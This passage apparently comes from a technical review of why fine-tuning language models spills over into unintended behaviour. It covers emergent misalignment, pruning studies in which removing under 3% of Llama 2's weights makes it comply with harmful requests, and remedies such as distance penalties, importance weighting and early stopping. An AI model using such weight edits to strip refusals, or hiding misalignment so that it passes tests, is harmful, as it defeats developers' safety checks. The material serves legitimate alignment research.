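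The fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. The model behaved much as it did under noise when moved along the developers' own update, and its abilities declined sooner along the Alpaca update. Refusals collapsed quickly along the harmful update, but maths, coding and general knowledge held up about as well as under noise. This last result is the most informative, because length alone can't explain why the same update, at the same length, harmed one behaviour and not the other three.

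*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) calls the steepness of such curves "directional sensitivity" and defines it as the change in a safety score per unit moved along a given direction.

The comparison is limited because Chen and colleagues tested the fine-tuning directions on a single model and present those results as curves without exact numbers. They also give inconsistent widths for the safety basin under noise. In one place they report that refusals stay perfect up to 0.001 per weight, and in another that over 90% of random directions leave refusals untouched at 0.01. The order of the curves is therefore more reliable than their scale. Updates of equal length also need not teach the new task equally well. Noise teaches the model nothing, and the scores along each line measure old abilities, not learning of the new task. The experiment shows that long harmless updates exist,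 but not that a given task can be learned with one.

A score can also stay flat while the model's outputs change. Peng and colleagues found a basin only for safety, while abilities such as maths declined gradually from the start. Chen and colleagues found basins for all four behaviours and attribute the disagreement to scoring. They marked each answer as right or wrong, whereas Peng and colleagues scored abilities by the probabilities the model gave to answers, which change smoothly. Inside the basin, Qwen's sentences often changed while its final answers stayed correct, and even harmless rewording counts as spillover.

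#### Whether resistance to noise helps with fine-tuning

Random noise might still be a useful test if models that withstand it also withstand fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues defined a score for the average safety margin under noise, and LLaMA2 scored higher than Vicuna (85.3 against 73.3). After the same harmful fine-tuning, LLaMA2 also complied with harmful requests slightly less often, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

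Chen and colleagues found better evidence by training a 127-million-parameter GPT-2 model from scratch while adding noise to its weights, which widened its basins. When they then fine-tuned it on Alpaca, it lost less of its earlier performance than models trained with Adam alone or with two other robustness methods. So training a model to resist changes in random directions can also help it resist changes in the direction of fine-tuning, at least when the model is small.

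Larger models also have wider basins. Qwen2.5-0.5B hardly has one, and the basin of the 32-billion-parameter version is nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion-parameter version. The formula d/n doesn't explain this, because noise with standard deviation σ per weight moves the model by about σ√d within a d-dimensional subspace, however many other weights there are.

Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds in every direction, including the worst. It concerns a smoothed model, whose score is the average over copies with added noise of standard deviation σ. If this average is p before fine-tuning, then after an update of length D it is at least

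Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They report p of at least 0.9 for the safety of Qwen2.5-7B at σ = 0.003. With p = 0.9, the guaranteed score falls to 50% at D = 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.0038. Changing each of 7 billion weights by one ten-millionth already moves the model more than twice as far. The noise itself has a length of about 251, some 65,000 times the guaranteed distance. The guarantee is therefore of little use for most fine-tuning.

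### Removing selected weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 for the weights that refusals depend on. They multiplied each weight by its loss gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They did this once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions, then selected the weights that ranked high only for refusals.

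Setting fewer than 3% of the weights to zero in this way made the 7-billion-parameter model comply with nearly all harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 originally. Another version removed directions from each weight matrix instead of single weights, and needed to remove fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions available. In one case, the model complied with 71% of plain harmful requests while its accuracy remained at 0.58.

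Wei and colleagues also removed weights at random in a separate experiment on the weights that matter least for safety. In that experiment, removing a random 10% of the weights pushed accuracy below 0.5 and weakened refusals. Random removal thus damaged the whole model, while selective removal mainly weakened refusals.

Neither comparison holds the length of the update fixed. Setting a random 10% of the weights to zero is a large update, about 32% as long as the original weight vector (the square root of 0.1). The selection score also favours large weights, so removing a selected 3% probably moves the model farther than removing a random 3%. The design isolates which weights matter, but it doesn't show which direction does the most damage per unit of length.

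Wei and colleagues froze the weights most important for safety while fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary Alpaca examples, but this did not preserve its refusals either. The table gives the share of harmful requests the model complied with afterward.

| Share of all weights frozen | 10 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 89% |

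Fine-tuning apparently produced the same behaviour in other ways, so a short list of critical weights doesn't cover every dangerous direction. In 2024, Luxi He and colleagues found that some harmless training examples damage safety more than others, and traced the difference to the examples' gradients.

### Whether harmful datasets push the weights the same way

If only a few directions lead to broad misalignment, different harmful datasets should push the weights in the same directions. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* (Arturi et al., 2025) reports that they do. The weight updates from different narrow datasets had "relatively high" cosine similarities and lay in overlapping low-dimensional subspaces. Interpolating between the weights of two misaligned models produced models that were still coherent and broadly misaligned. A second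 version of the paper reports a similar linear structure in the models' activations, the numbers a network computes while processing text.

These findings are correlational. Two random updates to 7 billion weights have a typical cosine of about 0.00001, so almost any two real updates look similar by comparison. An update from harmless data in the same format is a stricter baseline, because it shows how much of the similarity comes from fine-tuning in general. Interpolation is not conclusive either, because the midpoint between two perpendicular updates would still contain half of each, and half an update may be enough to misalign a model.

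#### The first step of training

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) measures how strongly the first step of fine-tuning would make Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct favour misaligned answers over aligned ones on unrelated questions, and includes a harmless baseline. Adam's first step changes every trainable weight by the same amount, up or down, so all first steps are equally long and differ only in direction.

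| Direction | Cosine with the gradient towards misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with the link between request and answer destroyed | 0.0316 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Random | 0.0000029 |

Every step computed from real text points towards misaligned answers thousands of times more strongly than a random step, so a comparison with random directions alone would make all fine-tuning look dangerous. Steps from ordinary chat point towards misaligned answers more strongly than steps from insecure code.

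The content of the data has a smaller effect. When Nadaf compared insecure code with the same code presented as teaching material, the insecure version pointed more strongly towards misaligned answers in 69% of 75 groups of prompts. The difference was about 7% of the level common to both. After training, however, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and those trained on the teaching version 4.5% to 8.0%, the reverse of the expected order.

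Nadaf also measured the complete updates of three published, broadly misaligned models, which were trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Per unit of length, these updates pointed towards misaligned answers a fifth to a seventh as much as the first training step on insecure code did. The direction at the starting point therefore poorly predicts which model will end up misaligned.

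#### The persona subspace

To find a structure that exists before fine-tuning, Nadaf had the unmodified model process identical answers twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as carefully cautious. The differences in activations gave a 4-dimensional "persona" subspace for each of four subject areas, within a space of 5,120 dimensions. Pairs of these subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The random baseline d/n is 4/5,120, or 0.00078, so the overlap is 657 times chance. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801, so a large multiple of chance is again not specific to harm. However, about 82% of the shared persona subspace lies outside the one for style.

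The activations of the three published models shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random LoRA additions of matching form. But their weights may still have changed in different directions, since different weight changes can produce the same activations. When Nadaf added up four weight updates, each trained on one harmful dataset, the result raised the probability of misaligned answers less than three of the four updates did individually. That is hard to explain if all four updates have the same direction, though this measure saturates quickly.

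Nadaf did make one comparison between steps of equal length in the weights themselves. He built an 8-dimensional subspace from the published models' weight updates and measured the curvature of a behavioural loss within it, which gives the increase in loss for a small step of fixed length. The curvature was 6.9 times that of a matched random subspace. This supports the idea that direction matters, but the gap is far smaller than in the idealised calculation, where all other directions have no effect.

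#### Similar prompts and similar shifts

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) asked in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* why a fine-tuned model changes more on some off-target questions than on others. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with LoRA on insecure code or risky financial advice, and recorded the activations for each prompt before and after fine-tuning. They extracted 128 main directions from the shifts in activations on training prompts, and used them to reconstruct the shifts on test prompts with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9.

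The reconstruction worked better for test prompts whose original activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts. At the last token of the prompt, this overlap explained 26% to 84% of the variation, depending on the layer and the number of directions. Overlap with random directions explained only 3% to 5%. When Zhang and colleagues averaged over all tokens in a prompt, overlap with the training prompts explained less of the variation, 14% to 25%.

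We would expect this pattern from tangent-space overlap, though the Jacobian depends on more than activations. The evidence is correlational, because nobody changed the overlap to see whether the shifts changed with it. Zhang and colleagues also note in their ICML slides that they analysed one layer at a time and trained only with LoRA.

#### Blocking or adding the direction

Nadaf also tested causation by intervening on the original model's activations. Adding the persona direction raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 45.4% as the dose increased, while a random vector of the same length had no effect at any dose. For activation changes of equal length, the effect therefore depended on direction.

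He also removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful data. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension left it at 27.5%. But the model also failed to learn the trained task, and its score for giving the intended bad advice fell from 0.902 to 0. The same alignment judge produced both measures, so the drop in the task score isn't independent evidence. Still, there is no comparison in which the method helps when the models have learned the task equally well.

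Applying the same projection to the weight gradients gave the opposite result. The model learned the task almost as well as it did without the projection (0.819 against 0.902), but 26.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without it. This is probably because a subspace found in activations doesn't translate directly into the weight directions that produce the behaviour.

Nadaf then barred training from the 8-dimensional subspace built from the published weight updates. This lowered the model's preference for misaligned answers by 0.541 in log probability, while barring a random subspace of the same dimension lowered it by 0.149. The first constraint also cut the model's ability to portray a bad character on request, from 9.31 to 3.50 on a similar scale, while the random constraint left that ability intact. The share of actual answers that judges rated misaligned fell only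 slightly, from 22.6% to 20.9%.

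## Penalties on the distance from the original weights

A distance penalty makes it costly to move the weights. Instead of minimising only the loss L on the fine-tuning examples, training minimises

L(θ) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

With λ = 0 this is ordinary fine-tuning, and a larger λ keeps the weights closer to θ₀. The penalty also stops the weights from drifting indefinitely. In the analysis by Rahimi Afzal and colleagues, the upper bound on the distance from θ₀ grows with training time t if there is no penalty. With a penalty, the bound grows with (1 − e^(−λt))/λ, which never exceeds 1/λ.

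### The original weights or zero as the reference point

Ordinary weight decay has a similar formula, λ‖θ‖², but pulls the weights towards zero. That makes sense when training starts from random weights, but in fine-tuning it pulls the model away from its starting point, because a weight that the new task doesn't use shrinks towards zero even if older abilities depend on it.

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, proposed using the original weights as the reference point instead. They called the method L²-SP, with SP short for "starting point". They took image classifiers trained on ImageNet (objects) or Places 365 (scenes) and fine-tuned them on smaller datasets with a new final layer. To measure forgetting, they put the original final layer back and tested the network on its original task.

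| New task | New-task accuracy, decay towards zero | New-task accuracy, L²-SP | Points lost on original task, decay towards zero | Points lost on original task, L²-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6% | 84.2% | 24.1 | 5.3 |
| Dog breeds | 81.4% | 85.1% | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Objects, 30 images per class | 81.5% | 83.5% | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Objects, 60 images per class | 85.3% | 86.4% | 16.9 | 3.6 |

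The L²-SP models forgot less and learned the new task better, so learning less can't explain why they forgot less. But the baseline penalizes weights for being far from zero, which probably causes some of its forgetting. The table is therefore stronger evidence that the choice of reference point matters than that a distance penalty works better than fine-tuning with no penalty.

The new datasets were also small and fairly similar to the original ones. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) reports that L²-SP did worse than ordinary weight decay on datasets chosen to differ from ImageNet. If a task needs very different weights, staying close to the old ones lowers accuracy.

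With LoRA, ordinary weight decay pulls the model towards its original weights. The weights are W₀ + BA, where W₀ is frozen, and decay shrinks the two thin matrices A and B. If their product reaches zero, the original model is restored. However, the penalty applies to ‖A‖² + ‖B‖², not to ‖BA‖². By a standard result in linear algebra, the lowest possible value of ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² for a given product is twice the sum of the product's singular values, which are the sizes of its independent components. An update of length 1 has a minimum penalty of 2 if it has a single component, and 4 if it is spread evenly over four. Decay therefore pushes a LoRA adapter towards updates concentrated in a few directions, which may or may not be harmless.

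### Strong and weak directions

In a linear model, the effect of the penalty has an exact formula. A singular value decomposition of the fine-tuning Jacobian gives a set of perpendicular directions in weight space, each with a separate pattern of output changes. A step of length 1 along a direction changes the outputs by σ, and σ² is the direction's strength.

Say the outputs should change by r along one of these patterns. With squared error as the loss, a step of length d costs

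(σd − r)² + λd²

The penalised loss is lowest at d = σr/(σ² + λ), where the outputs change by σd = r × σ²/(σ² + λ). The penalised model therefore keeps a share σ²/(σ² + λ) of the edit along each direction. Li and colleagues derive the same formula as an approximation for other losses, with the curvature of the loss in place of σ².

With λ = 0.3, a direction of strength 1 keeps 0.77 of its edit and a direction of strength 0.1 keeps 0.25. The penalty shrinks the edit more along the weak direction because the same edit needs a longer step there. Without a penalty, an edit of 1 takes a step of 1 along the strong direction and 3.16 along the weak one.

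To see whether this is an improvement, suppose the task needs an edit of 1 along both directions. The penalised model makes 0.51 of the total edit. Scaling the whole unpenalised update by 0.51 gives a model that has learned the same amount by this measure.

| | Penalty, λ = 0.3 | Unpenalised update × 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task edit made | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Spillover left if it comes from the weak direction | 0.25 | 0.51 |
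| Spillover left if it comes from the strong direction | 0.77 | 0.51 |

Compared with shrinking the update, the penalty halves the spillover from the weak direction and increases the spillover from the strong one by half. It improves the trade-off between learning and spillover only when the spillover comes from the weak directions. The earlier two-weight example had only one direction to learn along, so the penalty could not change the ratio between learning and spillover. The penalised attention model of Awasthi and colleagues, which still had large spillover when overlap was large, may be a less extreme case of this.

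*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) applies similar reasoning to facts stored in a language model. When a model learns a new fact, the size of the weight change doesn't depend on how much that fact overlaps with any particular old one. Limiting the size therefore protects all old facts equally, rather than giving more protection to the vulnerable ones. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that constraining the weights is not enough to preserve refusals, because the model's activations can still drift.

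### Averaging the old and new weights

Developers can also move a model back towards its original weights after training, by averaging:

θ_α = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Here θ₁ stands for the fine-tuned weights. Trying another value of α takes no retraining. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), Wortsman and colleagues introduced this method as WiSE-FT for models such as CLIP, which can classify images without training on the specific task. According to *Text Descriptions are Compressive and Invariant Representations for Visual Learning* (2023), they found that fine-tuning improved accuracy on images like the training data and reduced it on other kinds of image, while averaging the weights helped on both. On ImageNet and five variants of it, the best fixed α was at most 0.4 percentage points better on average than an even mix (α = 0.5).

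In a linear model, averaging can't improve the ratio between edit and spillover, because it multiplies both by α. It can still improve accuracy, because accuracy changes only when an answer flips. In the two-weight example, the full update raises the training output by 1 and the off-target output by 0.6. If each answer flips when its output rises by 0.5, the full update flips both. With α = 0.6, the outputs rise by 0.6 and 0.36, so only the intended answer flips. This doesn't explain why averaging also helped on images like the training data, where it may have reduced overfitting.

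The method also depends on there being good models along the straight line between the two sets of weights. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) describes a fine-tuning method for which a medium α did not work as well as usual. This may be because the fine-tuned weights had left the low-loss region that most fine-tuned models share with the original.

All of these results concern accuracy on images, not harmful answers from language models.

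### When the broad change is the nearer one

The algebra does not show whether harmful spillover in language models is in strong or weak directions. For emergent misalignment, the best evidence is in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026), which examines why a model trained on bad medical advice becomes broadly misaligned instead of just learning to give bad medical advice.

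They had GPT-4o write harmless questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly incorrect one. In their preliminary results, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on 6,000 of the incorrect medical answers gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

Adding good advice from other fields to the training data did not confine the misalignment to medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when one in every six answers was bad. The misalignment disappeared only at a dilution of about 1 to 12, but at that level the model had failed to learn the task, giving bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

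Penalising changes in behaviour worked better. For each medical example, GPT-4o wrote a parallel one in another field, such as finance. During training, Soligo and colleagues penalised the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on these parallel examples. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. It had learned the task at least as well as the broadly misaligned model, so the model can represent a narrow solution.

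#### Comparing the narrow and general solutions

Soligo and colleagues then asked why ordinary fine-tuning doesn't find the narrow solution. They compared narrow and general solutions for rank-1 LoRA adapters, rank-32 LoRA adapters, and steering vectors, which are fixed vectors added to the activations. All three acted on a single layer in the middle of the network.

First they rescaled each solution to a range of lengths and measured the loss on the bad medical advice. The narrow solutions typically needed to be longer than the general ones to reach their lowest loss, and even at that length their loss was higher.

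Next they added noise by replacing each vector or adapter matrix x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is perpendicular to x, and increasing ε. The loss rose faster for the narrow solution at every noise level in all three set-ups.

Finally, the researchers removed the KL penalty from narrow models and kept training them on the bad medical advice. Both the steering vectors and the LoRA adapters went back to the general solution. So training moves away from the narrow solution, even when it starts there, unless something like the KL penalty prevents it.

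The published abstract of *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* still reports that the general solution has a lower loss, withstands perturbation better and has more influence on the model's predictions for pre-training text. In the preliminary results, the general solution was closer to the original weights than the narrow one, but its behaviour differed more from the original model's, with about twice the KL divergence on both medical and general questions.

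It may seem odd that a broadly misaligned model predicts bad medical advice better than a model specialised in it. One hypothesis is that the narrow model has to recognise whether a question is medical, and that the loss punishes rare mistakes heavily. Suppose a general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.105. A narrow model gives it 0.95 on 97% of the questions, but fails to recognise the other 3% as medical and gives it 0.01 there. Its average probability is higher, at 0.92, but its loss is 0.188. (These numbers are invented.)

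In a talk on the work, Soligo and colleagues acknowledged that their measures lack a strong theoretical grounding and that they had not tested whether the measures predict how a model will generalise. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment is very sensitive to minor properties of the training data. In its experiments, differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to realign a model almost at once. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why training on narrow data generalises so broadly.

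#### Why a distance penalty may then favour spillover

If the general solution has both a lower loss and a shorter update than the narrow one, then its penalized loss, L + λ‖θ − θ₀‖², is lower at every value of λ, and raising λ widens the gap. A distance penalty can shrink the general solution's update, but it does not favor the narrow solution.

In a small linear model, a change that affects all inputs can stay closer to the original weights than one that affects only the fine-tuning examples. Suppose fine-tuning should raise the output by 1 on each of 100 examples. Each output depends on its own weight, which raises it by 1 per unit, and on a weight shared by all inputs, including off-target ones, which raises it by 0.3 per unit.

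- The narrow solution raises each of the 100 separate weights by 1 and leaves the shared weight alone. Its length is √100 = 10, and it has no spillover.
- The nearest solution raises the shared weight by 3 and each separate weight by 0.1. Its length is √(9 + 1), or about 3.16, and it raises every off-target output by 0.9.

A penalty with λ = 3 multiplies the nearest solution by 0.77. The edit falls to 0.77 and the spillover to 0.69, so the ratio of spillover to edit is still 0.9. Changing the shared weight fits the data with less total change to the weights, because it helps with all 100 examples at once. If a malicious character could have written all the bad medical answers, changing the weights behind that character may also help fit all of those answers at once.

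With only four examples, the nearest solution would make 26% of the edit through the shared weight. This fits another preliminary finding by Soligo and colleagues, that repeated training on very few examples (about four for a rank-1 adapter and 15 to 25 for a rank-32 adapter) can produce a narrow model. However, these models gave bad medical advice much less often, so they had not learned the task as well.

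Shrinking the general solution may also only hide it. When Soligo and colleagues used a weaker KL penalty, some models showed no misalignment until the researchers scaled up the weight update. The update already contained the general direction, but too little of it to affect the answers. A model trained with a strong distance penalty could pass a misalignment test for the same reason.

#### Experiments with distance penalties

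No one seems to have published a test of a plain distance penalty against emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares five defences, none of which penalises distance between weights. The most similar one penalises distance between activations.

Some indirect evidence comes from studies that varied the training settings. In experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues, weight decay mostly reduced learning and spillover together, but weight decay penalizes distance from the original weights only when it is applied to an adapter. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules to look for other solutions to one narrow task. They found no strong runs that were better aligned on general questions at a similar or lower training loss.

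The closest direct test concerns subliminal learning. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) told a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that it loves cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on 10,000 of these sequences, without the instruction about cats, and asked the copy for its favourite animal. Some runs included an L2 penalty (weight decay) on the LoRA matrices, and others an L1 penalty, which moves each entry towards zero by a fixed amount.

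| LoRA rank | Penalty | Answers naming cats |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | 62% |
| 128 | None | 0% |
| 128 | L2 | 78% |
| 128 | L1 | 80% |
| 256 | L2 | 79% |
| 256 | L1 | 71% |

Without a penalty, the rank-256 model also barely acquired the preference. The penalties increased the spillover from almost nothing to a large majority of answers. At rank 128, the L2 penalty also concentrated the update. The strongest direction in each weight matrix accounted for 87% of the update's squared length, compared with 15% without a penalty, and that direction alone was enough to produce the preference. We would expect this from the formula for LoRA decay, which gives a smaller penalty to an update with one component than to an equally long update with many.

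More data had a similar effect. Every LoRA rank that Feng and colleagues tested acquired the preference strongly from 500,000 different sequences, while repeating 10,000 sequences up to 40 times helped the higher ranks much less. With 100,000 different sequences, even plain gradient descent passed on the preference, contrary to the earlier report that this requires an optimiser such as Adam. In the linear example, the shared weight also contributes more as the number of different examples grows.

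The experiment shows that distance penalties don't always reduce spillover, but not that they usually increase it. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates and penalty strengths that gave the most transfer, rather than comparing models that had learned the number task equally well. A liking for cats is also a much simpler trait than misalignment. The penalties mattered far less in full fine-tuning, where they act on the distance from all the original weights. In a related experiment with ordinary text answers instead of numbers, a squared-distance penalty raised the transfer of a preference from 14% to only 21%.

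### Weighting the penalty by importance

A plain distance penalty charges the same for every weight. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, charges more for the weights that the old behaviour depends on:

L(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_j (θ_j − θ₀_j)²

The importance F_j comes from the Fisher information matrix, which says how much the model's output probabilities change for a small step in each parameter direction. It is defined as

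F = E[ g gᵀ ], where g is the gradient of ln p(y | x) at θ₀

with the average running over inputs x and over outputs y drawn from the original model's own probabilities. For a small update Δ, the KL divergence between the original and the updated model is about ½ΔᵀFΔ. The Fisher matrix thus converts a distance in weights into a distance in behaviour, but only for the inputs in the average.

The full matrix has one entry for every pair of weights, or 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries for 8 billion weights. Elastic weight consolidation keeps only the diagonal, with one entry F_j per weight.

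Suppose a linear model with two weights is fine-tuned to raise its output on the input (1, 1) by 1, and the off-target input is (1, 0). The smallest update that does this is (0.5, 0.5), which changes the off-target output by 0.5. The off-target output depends only on the first weight, so F₁ is positive and F₂ is zero. The weighted penalty therefore leads to the update (0, 1), which makes the full edit without changing the off-target output. This update has length 1, compared with 0.71 for the smallest one, so protecting the off-target behaviour here requires moving farther from the original weights.

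The diagonal isn't always enough. In the earlier example with training input (1, 0) and off-target input (0.6, 0.8), the update (1, −0.75) was harmless because its two weight changes cancel on the off-target input. Accounting for this cancellation requires the full matrix. A diagonal penalty treats each weight change separately, so (1, 0) still has the lowest penalty of any full edit.

#### Results with importance weights

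Li and colleagues also tried a Fisher-weighted version of L²-SP, estimating each parameter's importance on the original training images. It lost 0.4 to 0.6 points less accuracy on the original task than plain L²-SP, and its accuracy on the new task was equal or up to 0.4 points lower. Most of the improvement over ordinary weight decay therefore came from changing the reference point from zero to the original weights, rather than from the Fisher weighting.

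*Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to LoRA in a method called LaLoRA. The "La" refers to the Laplace approximation, which treats the original model's loss as a quadratic function around its weights. LaLoRA penalises movement most in the directions where this function curves most sharply. The basic version measures the curvature for each adapter weight by its diagonal Fisher entry, so the penalty has the same form as elastic weight consolidation.

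The pre-training data of most language models is not public, so Sliwa and colleagues used three public test sets as stand-ins: WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), ARC Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation). They estimated the importance from one batch of each, then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on GSM-8K, a set of school maths problems, and averaged the results over three runs.

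| Method | Accuracy on the three older tasks | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA without a penalty | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| Plain L2, weak | 63.3% | 24.8% |
| LaLoRA, weak | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| Plain L2, strong | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| LaLoRA, strong | 64.9% | 24.0% |

The weak plain penalty preserved 2.4 more points on the older tasks at the same maths accuracy, so for this kind of forgetting a distance penalty does more than hold back learning. LaLoRA did about as well at the weak setting, and its small advantage is well within the variation between runs. The importance weights made a difference at the strong setting, where the plain penalty lowered maths accuracy by 6.4 points and LaLoRA lowered it by only 0.8. Sliwa and colleagues confirmed that LaLoRA mainly changed the weights it had rated unimportant.

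#### Behaviour missing from the importance data

That mechanism becomes a problem when the data used to estimate importance leaves out a behaviour worth protecting. Suppose the last two-weight example has a third input, (0, 1), that was left out of the importance estimate. The nearest solution, (0.5, 0.5), changes the output for this input by 0.5. The weighted penalty protects the first weight by moving the whole edit to the second, which changes that output by 1, twice as much as the nearest solution does.

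Unlike a plain distance penalty, importance weights need to be estimated on data that covers the possible side effects. A developer who expects refusals to weaken can include harmful requests in that data, but would have no reason to include questions about human enslavement without expecting medical training to change the model's views on it.

The data used to estimate the weights' importance doesn't have to match the protected behaviour exactly. When Sliwa and colleagues used WinoGrande or ARC Challenge alone, the model still forgot less on all three tests, although using all three datasets gave the best result. But these all test commonsense or scientific reasoning, and refusals or the model's persona may depend on weights that matter little for such questions.

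## Small learning rates and early stopping

Lowering the learning rate while keeping the number of steps the same makes the weights move less, so the result resembles stopping early. But if training instead continues until the loss stops falling, the smaller steps may only take longer to reach the same weights.

### Fast and slow directions

A linear model shows both effects. Gradient descent on half the squared error works on each direction of the fine-tuning Jacobian separately. Along a direction of strength σ², each step removes a share ησ² of the remaining error. For small steps, the share of the edit learned after t steps is therefore about

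1 − exp(−ησ²t)

The fine-tuned model depends almost entirely on the product of the learning rate η and the number of steps, so 3,000 steps with η = 0.001 give almost the same model as 300 steps with η = 0.01. With enough steps, the share approaches 1 along every direction that affects the training outputs. This holds for any η below 2 divided by the largest strength. Above that limit, the steps overshoot and training diverges. At convergence, a smaller learning rate therefore gives the same weights and the same spillover as a larger stable one.

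Before convergence, the model has learned more of the edit along strong directions than along weak ones. After 300 steps with η = 0.01, it has learned 0.95 of the edit along a direction of strength 1, but only 0.26 along a direction of strength 0.1. If the task depends on the strong direction and the side effect on the weak one, stopping at this point keeps 95% of the task and 26% of the side effect. With the directions swapped, it keeps 26% of the task and 95% of the side effect. A distance penalty also favours strong directions, but it did so less sharply in the earlier example, keeping 0.77 of the edit along the strong direction and 0.25 along the weak one.

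Early stopping therefore helps when the model learns the task quickly and the side effect slowly. This couldn't happen in the two-weight example because it has only one direction.

Language models are not linear, and large steps can take them out of the lazy regime. A small learning rate could then lead to different weights than a large one, even when both models have learned the task equally well. The linear theory can't predict whether the model trained with the small learning rate would have less spillover.

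### Early stopping and emergent misalignment

The most extensive test of early stopping is by Schreiber and Goldstein, who fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code. For the open models, they trained rank-32 LoRA adapters for one pass over 5,400 examples, or about 40 steps, and repeated nearly all runs with a second random seed. Another language model scored three completions of each of the 240 test prompts for alignment, from 0 to 10. A run counted as misaligned if its average score was significantly below that of the matching run on secure code.

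Two open models became misaligned in both runs and three in only one, for a total of seven affected runs. For each of these runs, Schreiber and Goldstein took the latest saved checkpoint that did not differ significantly from its twin. They measured task learning on held-out coding requests, with the original model at 0% and the fully trained model at 100%.

| Model | Run | Last "safe" step, of 40 | Task learned by then |
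|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 2 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 2 | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 28 | 87.2% |

In five of the seven runs, stopping training early avoided measurable misalignment while the model still learned at least 90% of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from overtraining. In their account, the model learns the narrow task first, and further gradient updates then affect areas with related meanings. In the linear picture, writing insecure code would be a strong direction and broad misalignment a weak one.

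OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the final model, so the researchers could not stop GPT-4o's training early. They considered training it on successive slices of the data, but small slices produced no measurable change and large ones went past the turning point. Instead, they lowered the learning rate to 0.03 times the default. GPT-4o kept 97.7% of its task performance, while the gap between it and its counterpart trained on secure code shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56.

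Under the linear formula, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default for the same number of steps is like stopping 3% of the way through training. GPT-4o still learned nearly the whole task, so the default settings probably train it far longer than this task needs. But Schreiber and Goldstein tried only one reduced rate and had no earlier checkpoints at the default rate to compare it with, so their experiment can't show whether small steps had any effect that stopping early would not.

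### How safe the early checkpoints are

A checkpoint declared "safe" because it showed no significant difference from its twin could still be more than a point less aligned. Among the fully trained models, one DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run scored 1.34 points below its twin but did not count as misaligned, because the result was too noisy to be significant (p = 0.205). A Qwen3-30B-Base run did count, although it scored only 1.00 point below its twin. Schreiber and Goldstein also used the same test to choose the checkpoints and to declare them safe, which favours checkpoints that scored well by luck.

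Two seeds are also too few to establish when to stop training. The two Qwen3-235B runs differed only in their random seed, but one was safe until step 24 and the other until step 12. A developer who used the first run's stopping point for the second would have stopped too late. Each run therefore needs its own monitoring, which removes one advantage of proximity-based mitigation, that it doesn't require a list of possible side effects.

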